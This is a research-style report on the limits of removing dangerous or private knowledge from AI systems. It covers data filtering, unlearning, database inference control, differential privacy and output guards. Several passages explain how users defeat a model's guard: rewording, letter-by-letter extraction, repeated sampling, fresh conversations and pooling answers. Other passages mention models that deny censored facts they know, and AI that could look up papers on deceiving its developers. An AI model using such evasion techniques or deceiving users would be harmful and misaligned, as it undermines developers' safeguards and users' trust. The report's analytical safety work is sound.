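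O'Brien and colleagues don't consider running 10,000 training steps much of an obstacle, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous texts would require rarer expertise.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions, and that the documents were too inconsistent to instill a coherent false belief.

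### Filtering out medicine but keeping biology

Chen and colleagues' filtering experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. A classifier scored each document for dangerous information about weapons, and a new model was trained only on documents that scored below a chosen threshold. Its accuracy on the WMDP benchmark was 30.8 percent, versus 33.7 percent for a model trained on unfiltered data. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Harmless abilities did not fall significantly at this threshold, but stricter filtering reduced them, mainly in chemistry and biology.

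Some of the remaining two thirds may be due to harmful documents that the filter missed. Chen and colleagues built six classifiers and compared them on documents written by a language model. The best one took too much compute to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used in the comparison.

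A document can also be harmless as a whole but contain a few harmful sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous field, while preserving biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they discarded whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

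This comes close to a direct test of inference, because much of medicine depends on biology. A model trained on how the heart and kidneys work could in principle deduce some of a drug's effects on them. These models were trained on biology and still failed the medical exams. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with size, although one might have expected larger models to reconstruct more of what was missing. But even the largest model was tiny by current standards, and one that can reason at length in writing might deduce much more from the same biology.

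A filtered model can still learn the subject from new text. To make that harder, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated training on filtered data with gradient ascent on medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This may be useful for a developer who releases a model's weights, but it is a less clean test of closure, since gradient ascent may have suppressed an answer the model could otherwise infer.

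It is hard to know how many companies filter their data this way. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's coauthors, said the large AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI did report removing hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of the open-weight model it released that year.

### Hacking without hacking lessons

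In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published figures for a model in actual use, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it. The model had become steadily better at breaking into software during development, although nobody had set out to teach it that (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever works. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed the security material and tasks but kept general programming.

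Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

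Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version still gained 47.7 points over K3, about five sixths of the 57.2 points gained by the version with that material.

General programming skill probably explains a good part of this. Whether a program has a flaw depends on its code and on how computers execute it, and a good programmer understands both. Someone who learns to fix a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory also learns what an attacker would look for. In Moonshot's test, the model also received the program's source code and a short hint, so many of the premises were already in the prompt.

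Exploiting a security flaw also takes a long time and involves many setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the gap between K3 and the best models more to poor reliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic security knowledge. K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. If this made it more persistent and better at recovering from mistakes, its hacking would have improved even without new training on security.

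We can't conclude, though, that general skill accounts for the whole 81 percent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with further training, so it presumably inherited what K3 already knew about hacking. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published by the US standards agency NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The experiment therefore compares two ways of continuing to train a model that already knew about hacking.

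K3's score is also a questionable baseline. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at exploits. If K3 learned from another model's outputs, and those outputs contained little hacking, its 33.3 percent understates what a model with its general programming ability could do. Some of K3.1 Pro's improvement would then be its exploit skill catching up with its programming skill. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to train a model without security material from the beginning, then give it the same general practice.

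### Putting the fact back through the prompt

Even a perfect filter controls only what the model learns in training. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this is a basic limit on removing knowledge. They divide knowledge into axioms, the basic facts and assumptions, and theorems, which the model can derive from the axioms. In their toy zoology with the banned tiger, "big" and "striped" are axioms and "tiger" is a theorem, so a user can restore it through the prompt as long as the axioms remain.

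They use the term "ununlearning" for this. If M is the original model, M̂ the model without the forbidden knowledge, and X̂ a set of questions about that knowledge, ununlearning succeeds when:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With a suitable prompt, a model that lacks the knowledge answers about as well as one that has it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can do better than never training on the material, and that this argument about prompting applies even to a model that never trained on it. They conclude that a developer also has to filter what users ask and what the model answers.

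Shumailov and colleagues' more serious example is a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but knows a lot of chemistry. A user describes a substance with the right properties, without naming it, and the model works out how to make one. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of O'Brien's project, uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model ignorant of bomb-making is unlikely to help even if it never refuses. The outcome depends on how much chemistry the model still knows and how well it reasons. Shumailov and colleagues did not test this experimentally, and working out a recipe is much harder than recognizing a tiger from its definition.

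It also matters how much the user has to supply. A user who types in the forbidden fact c learns nothing when the model repeats it. But if a filter has removed c and h and left f, a user who types in only h can get c, which was in neither the training data nor the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the easier case. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on dangerous biology. An expert would know the answer, and a layperson could find it in the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed their knowledge of these facts but not their ability to read and use them. The test doesn't measure how well a filtered model can combine a supplied premise with what it already knows, as in the bomb example.

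Models with circuit breaking did badly on these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because the method disrupts any processing of the subject. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against both kinds of question. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on dangerous papers and then also gave them the abstracts, every defense they had tried failed.

For some bans, the developer wants the model to use the fact when a prompt supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2026) considers models that have unlearned private information, such as someone's income, or the text of copyrighted books. A person whose income the model has forgotten may still want help with a tax form that states it. The paper reports that six leading unlearning methods all made models worse at using removed facts when the prompt contained them. Adding a term to the training objective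 restored this ability almost to its original level, and the model still couldn't produce the facts when the prompt didn't contain them.

Filtering by itself leaves a model able to use facts that someone supplies, so it suits privacy bans better than weapons bans. In a privacy case, the person who supplies the fact is often entitled to it, and the harm would come from the model telling someone else. In a weapons case, the harm comes from what the model can do with the fact, regardless of who supplied it, so the ban fails if the model can still use the fact.

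### What search adds

A model with a search tool can look up the missing premise without relying on the user to supply it. If a developer filters h out of the training data, the model can still fetch a page that contains it.

O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly, so the model would add little. This is a good answer when one page states the forbidden fact, but a weaker one when the fact follows from several technical papers, because a layperson may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a library and still needed three person-years to work out a design from its books.

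Search is a particular problem for bans that aim to limit the AI's own plans. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, to make models less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it. An AI with web access could find these papers when it had a use for them. Filtering might still make it less likely to think of looking, but the developer would also have to restrict the AI's searches. The developer can do that while the model runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can connect the model to an unrestricted search tool.

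### One fact or a whole field

O'Brien's and Rathi's filters removed much of a field, but banning a specific fact requires a filter that can pick out that fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against harmful capabilities that depend on broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency such as writing insults doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented it.

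This explanation distinguishes knowledge from behavior, but a single fact is also knowledge, and in one way it is easy to filter out. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that simple keyword filters can remove specific facts or historical events, while removing an abstract idea or a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier. A government could use such filters to remove an episode of a country's history from training data. Anyone who publishes a filtered data set could also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing.

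Keyword searches can find documents that state a fact, but not those that only imply it, such as separate pages about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father. A censor who removes every document that mentions a massacre has the same problem. A model may still infer that something happened in the city if it reads that the university closed for a month, the hospitals ran out of blood and dozens of families are still looking for their children.

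Filtering out a whole field avoids this problem by removing premises and conclusions together. The developer doesn't have to find the kernels of each forbidden fact, because most kernels probably contain at least one belief from the field. This is a contraction that removes far more than the minimum. It fails if a kernel lies entirely outside the field, as may happen when general programming knowledge is enough to find a security flaw.

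The margin also covers many harmless documents. O'Brien's list of terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and the name of a common laboratory enzyme. The strong filter could remove an article explaining how a vaccine trains the immune system because it contains the first two terms. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it should have, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. The small drop in general test scores is a poor measure of this loss, since most of the questions had nothing to do with viruses or immunity.

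Banning dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, hurts the people who need it for good purposes. Doctors and patients would lose most from a model filtered like Rathi and Radford's, which gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions. Moonshot notes that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software, especially old programs that nobody regularly checks. A company defending such a program needs to know how an attacker would exploit it. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was not trained on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and crops. Researchers who design vaccines or study plant diseases might want those genomes.

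More precise filters can reduce these losses, as Rathi and Radford did by removing tokens instead of documents. But *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. For example, how a virus enters a cell is a premise for working out both how to make it more infectious and how to block it with a drug. Even a filter that made no mistakes would have to either keep this fact and leave it available to attackers, or remove it and withhold it from drug designers.

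A developer can instead give different users different premises. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for trusted users. This relies on the model's ability to use facts it never learned. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another option, which is to train the network so that dual-use knowledge collects in a small group of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in the version for approved researchers.

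## Can the premises stay if the system is barred from stating the conclusion?

Filtering and unlearning change the information a model contains. A developer could instead leave every record of Camila's family in the system and control only its answers. Database researchers have studied this option since the 1970s, because hospitals and government offices often want to answer most questions about their records while keeping a few facts secret.

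### Permitted answers that add up to a secret

Most databases rely on access control, which specifies who may read what. Suppose a company lets its staff see which department everyone works in and what salaries each department pays, but not what any named person earns. John Doe works in sales, and the only salary in sales is $50,000. Anyone who reads both lists can work out what he earns without breaking a rule. Computer scientists call this the inference problem, and Farkas and Jajodia survey it in *The Inference Problem* (2002). Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, in *NCSC Technical Report*, treat it together with aggregation, where a collection of facts is more sensitive than any one of them. For example, an intelligence agency's whole staff directory is more sensitive than one phone number.

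Access control misses such combinations because it judges each request separately. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out in *Secure Databases* (1979) that even the more advanced mechanisms of their time ignored what the data meant and kept no record of what they had already released. Their table of political contributions shows only totals for groups, such as $540,000 for oil, but a user who can also get the total for every oil company except one can find that company's contribution by subtraction. No algorithm can find all the dangerous combinations in advance for every possible set of records and rules.

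### A censor that keeps a log

Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet proposed a different approach in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (1983), which developed into a field called controlled query evaluation. A program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it. Biskup (2016) explains in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* that the censor needs a list of potential secrets, an assumption about what the user already knows, and a log of the answers so far. The censor gives an answer only if the log, with that answer added, would still not imply any of the secrets.

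Suppose that the only potential secret is c, the statement that Wyatt is Camila's child, and that the user already knows the rule r. The user asks whether Camila's husband is Xavier (h). The censor truthfully says yes, because h and r don't imply c without f, the statement that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The user then asks about f. The log already contains h and r, so adding f would imply c, and the censor refuses. If the user had asked about Wyatt's father first, the censor would have answered that question and refused the one about Camila's husband.

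The premises can all stay in the database, but the system can't give them all to the same user. Developers who unlearn or filter facts have to choose which premise to give up, whereas here the user makes the choice by asking one question before another. The system tells the whole truth for as long as it can, a policy that Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025) call the "longest honeymoon" in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*. They reason that the system can't know what the user will ask later, and that people probably ask first about what matters most to them. A censor that decided in advance to release h and never f would be just as safe, but it would turn away a user who only wanted to know who Wyatt's father was.

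### When a refusal gives the secret away

A censor that refuses only when the true answer would reveal a secret is not safe, because the refusal itself can reveal the secret. Suppose a user asks whether Wyatt is Camila's child. If he weren't, the censor would have no reason to withhold the answer, so a refusal means that he is. Likewise, once the user knows about Camila's marriage, a refusal to say whether Xavier is Wyatt's father must mean yes, and c follows.

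People face this problem too. *Glomarization FAQ* takes its name from the American intelligence practice of neither confirming nor denying something. It gives the example of someone who truthfully tells the police that he has never killed anyone, robbed a bank or sold drugs, but refuses to say whether he has urinated in public. The police can infer from his refusal that he has. To keep this secret without lying, he has to refuse to answer questions about every crime, including those he didn't commit.

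Biskup's rule for a refusing censor works the same way. Unless the log already implies the answer, the censor considers both "yes" and "no", and refuses if either would reveal a secret. After confirming Camila's marriage, it therefore refuses to say whether Xavier is Wyatt's father. The user can't infer anything from the refusal, because the censor would refuse whichever answer was true. As a result, it sometimes withholds a harmless answer.

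"I don't know" can be just as revealing. Suppose an agency's directory omits a person's job only if that person is a spy. If someone asks about the job and the system answers "I don't know", it reveals that the person is a spy. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, show that a censor that works by refusing to answer must sometimes refuse even when it could truthfully say that the database has no answer. Their censor has three kinds of refusal that look unnecessary at first, but they prove that removing any of them would make it unsafe.

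Bonatti and colleagues give an example in which a false answer exposes the secret. Applied to Camila's family, suppose Wyatt is her only child and a user asks whether she has any children. "Yes" doesn't imply c, so the censor says yes. When the user asks for their names, the censor has to hide Wyatt, so it returns an empty list. A user who knows that the censor protects c and lies only when it must can now infer that the child is Wyatt. If Camila also had a daughter called Ruth, the censor could safely have listed only Ruth. Since Wyatt is the only child, it should have denied from the start that Camila had any children.

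Extra caution can also backfire. When two premises are equally good candidates for removal, one might withhold both and keep only what would be true whichever one went. Bonatti and colleagues show that a censor built on this idea can leak. It would confirm that Xavier is either Camila's husband or Wyatt's father, since this is true whichever record it keeps. It would then deny that he is her husband, and deny that he is Wyatt's father. A user who knows the method can reason as follows:

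1. The first answer means that every safe selection of facts contains h or f.
2. The denial of the marriage means that some safe selection lacks h. It must contain f, and safe selections contain only true facts, so f is true.
3. In the same way, the denial about Wyatt's father means that h is true.

### Refusing, lying, or both

Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proposed in 1995 that a censor could lie instead of refusing. After confirming Camila's marriage, it would say that Xavier is not Wyatt's father. A lie doesn't arouse suspicion the way a refusal might, but all the censor's later answers have to be consistent with it.

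Lying is harder when there are several secrets. Suppose the censor must hide two statements, that Wyatt is Camila's child and that Ruth is, and only the first is true. A user asks whether at least one of them is her child. If the censor truthfully says yes and later denies that Wyatt is, the user will conclude that Ruth is. If it denies both, it contradicts its first answer. Biskup's rule is therefore that a lying censor should lie whenever the true answer would imply that at least one secret is true, even if it wouldn't show which one.

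A censor can also combine the two methods. It tells the truth if that is harmless, lies if only the truth would reveal a secret, and refuses if both the truth and the lie would. The table compares the three censors in two separate conversations. In the first two rows, c is the only secret. In the other three, whether Ruth is Camila's child is also a secret.

| Question | Truth | Refusing censor | Lying censor | Combined censor |
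|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Camila's husband Xavier? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Wyatt's father Xavier? | Yes | Refuses | No | No |
| Is Wyatt or Ruth Camila's child? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is Wyatt Camila's child? | Yes | Refuses | No | Refuses |
| Is Ruth Camila's child? | No | Refuses | No | Refuses |

All three censors are safe in the same sense. For each secret, there is another database in which the secret is false, which fits everything the user knew beforehand and would have produced the same answers. In the first conversation, this could be a database where Xavier is married to Camila but Wyatt belongs to another family. The refusing censor would again confirm the marriage and refuse the question about Wyatt's father. The lying and combined censors would again say that Xavier is not Wyatt's father, which would be true in this database.

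A user who knows the lying censor's rules therefore learns no more from its "no" about Wyatt's father than from a refusal, but a user who doesn't know them ends up with a false belief. Biskup and Weibert note that this can be unacceptable in a hospital, where doctors need reliable information to choose the right medicine.

Which method gives the most useful answers depends partly on what users know about the censor. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that if users don't know what is secret, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. If they do know, the censor has to be more restrictive, because users can work out why it refused. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) argues for the combined method when users know what is secret, because it can be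 more helpful than either method alone. For instance, if Wyatt's father were someone else, the combined censor would say so, while the refusing censor would refuse to answer. Bonatti and colleagues think designers should assume that an attacker knows the list of secrets and the censor's rules, since the attacker may be an insider.

The censor guarantees only that the secret could be false. If it has no rule that mentions surnames, for instance, it will confirm that Xavier and Wyatt share one, which is enough for a good guess at the secret. Some later censors instead keep the probability of each secret below a chosen limit, but the designer then has to know how likely users consider each possibility.

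Checking for implications can also take too much computation. Bonatti and colleagues found that an ordinary database query can perform this check with little computation for yes-or-no questions in a simple logic. For questions that ask for a list, such as the names of Camila's children, the check is intractable in general. For some richer rule languages, Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues proved in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) that no algorithm can always determine whether a best possible censor of a certain kind exists.

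### What no useful database can promise

A censor's guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the user already knows. If the user has read Wyatt's birth announcement and the censor doesn't account for this, a truthful answer about Camila's marriage gives away c. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard meant to keep a database safe whatever its users knew, by which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from the database that they couldn't have learned without it.

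Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it gives her exact height, whether or not she is in the database. The average and the remark form a kernel of her height, and the database's owner controls only the average.

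The general proof shows that for any useful database there is some hint with this effect. A useful database must give answers its users couldn't have predicted, and these answers can serve as the key to a code. Suppose the secret is the number 2719 and the database's answers contain the digits 8065. Someone who knows both adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and gets the hint 0774. If 8065 were random, 0774 alone would reveal nothing about the secret, because every four-digit secret is equally compatible with it. Anyone who can query the database can subtract 8065 in the same way and recover 2719. Dwork's proof does this with strings of bits, and also covers answers that are only partly random and databases that blur their answers slightly.

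A public database gives the same answers to the people its owner wants to inform and the people its owner worries about, and these may be the same people. Encryption doesn't have this problem because the recipient of a message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks.

The theorem means that a developer who bans a fact can't guarantee its secrecy without assuming something about what users know, unless the system tells them nothing useful. It doesn't show that anyone will come across a damaging hint. Whoever made the coded hint had to know the secret already and could have told it directly. The height example is more realistic, because people often say such things without meaning to reveal anything.

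Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, makes a different promise. A harmful disclosure may still happen, but adding your record to the database hardly affects how probable it is. Let K be the procedure that produces the database's answers, with some randomness. For any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S]

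The number ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 11 percent more likely. Someone could still learn Terry Gross's height, but her own record would make that only slightly more likely.

One way to keep this promise is to add random noise to each answer. The amount depends on the question's sensitivity, which is how much one record can change the true answer. The question "How many people in the database are taller than six feet?" has a sensitivity of 1, since one person changes the count by at most 1. If the typical size of the noise is σ, then ε is the sensitivity divided by σ. Noise of about 10 therefore gives ε = 0.1 for this question, and it hardly affects a count of 50,000 people.

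If a user could ask the same question 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average answer would usually be off by only 1 or 2. The designer must therefore treat the 100 answers as one question with a sensitivity of 100, which requires 100 times as much noise for the same protection. The protection is also weaker for groups. At ε = 0.1, the records of 50 people together could make an outcome up to e⁵ (about 148) times as probable.

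This makes differential privacy a poor tool for banning most facts. It can hide one person's contribution to a statistic, but a question such as who Wyatt's father is depends entirely on one record. Adding enough noise to protect that record would make the answer useless. The method is also designed to let through facts about the world that many records support, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. How to make a weapon is closer to this kind of fact than to a person's height, because removing any one document hardly affects whether a system can learn it.

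### A guard for a language model

Chatbot developers also try to control what a system reveals by training the model to refuse, putting instructions in its prompt, or using a second program to check questions and answers. In this report, "the guard" means whichever part of the system enforces the ban.

A guard can't block a fact it can't recognize. A database censor protects c only if someone has listed c. If the guard is an instruction in the prompt not to reveal that Wyatt is Camila's child, the instruction mentions the forbidden fact, as in awareness logic. If a separate program does the checking, the main model may never have encountered c, but the system as a whole still contains it, as with the Spiderman filter.

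The guard doesn't need the information that c is true, though. A refusing censor withholds an answer if either "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret, so it can decide without checking the record. Its list can therefore name every child in town as a possible child of Camila's, and someone who stole the list wouldn't learn which child is hers. A lying censor needs the true answer because it has to give the opposite.

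Blocking a whole list of sentences also keeps users from finding the banned fact by trial and error. If the guard blocked only "Wyatt is Camila's child", a user could ask the system to write the same sentence with a hundred different names and see which one it blocked, so the guard has to block all hundred. If the system has told the user that Camila married Xavier, it must also refuse to say whether Xavier is the father of any of the people named, even though for most of them the answer is a harmless no.

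Contraction removes a belief however it is worded, and a guard must likewise block the forbidden fact in any wording. The fact might appear in French, in a poem, or as "Xavier's wife is Wyatt's mother". A user could also ask how many letters are in the name of Camila's only child, then ask for each letter in turn. None of these answers states c, but a few of them are enough to determine it. To catch them, the guard has to work out what the answers imply together, so it needs to reason about as well as the people trying to get past it. A keyword filter can't do this. Using a capable model works much better, but it puts the same reasoning that leads to the forbidden fact inside the system.

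A database censor applies the same rule every time, whereas a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness. If the model refuses a question 999 times and answers it once, a user who keeps asking gets the answer. Repeating the question helps less when the model lies, because the user has to tell which of its answers is true. Several Chinese models, for example, deny or play down facts that the government censors, although other ways of questioning them show that they have learned these facts.

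Users can also get around a guard by starting a new conversation, if the chatbot keeps no record of earlier ones. A user can ask about Camila's marriage in one conversation and Wyatt's father in another, and each answer is harmless given the rest of its conversation. Two people who share their answers can do the same, because c is distributed knowledge between them. Bonatti and colleagues deal with collusion by treating all users as one person with a single log. This is safe, but once anyone has asked about Camila's marriage, nobody can find out who Wyatt's father is.

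With a single log for all users, a popular system would soon have been asked about most of the premises, and from then on the guard would withhold the same facts from everyone. The developer would in effect have contracted the system's public answers, and the earliest users' questions would have determined which premises were removed. The AI would still have the withheld premises and could use them in its own plans.

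### A court order against a conclusion

In 1979, the United States government asked a court to act as this kind of guard when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked from published sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had also started from unclassified material, but the government had hired them and kept their results secret.

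The magazine's lawyers argued that the information was already public. The government replied that the article brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, so an idea can be secret from the moment someone has it. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a country develop the weapon faster. In March he barred the magazine from publishing the restricted parts while the case continued.

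The lawsuit was also an informative refusal. Readers without a clearance had no good way to tell whether Morland's account was right until the government went to court, which it was unlikely to do over a harmless mistake. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's statements in the case had revealed sensitive information. Officials classified their letter, but a student newspaper in California published it. To avoid confirming anything, the government would have had to treat correct and incorrect articles alike, either suing over many worthless ones or ignoring them all.

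The order also applied only to the magazine and the people working with it, while most of the premises were available to anyone. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account and sent it to a senator and several newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published it on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had decided whether the order was constitutional, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.
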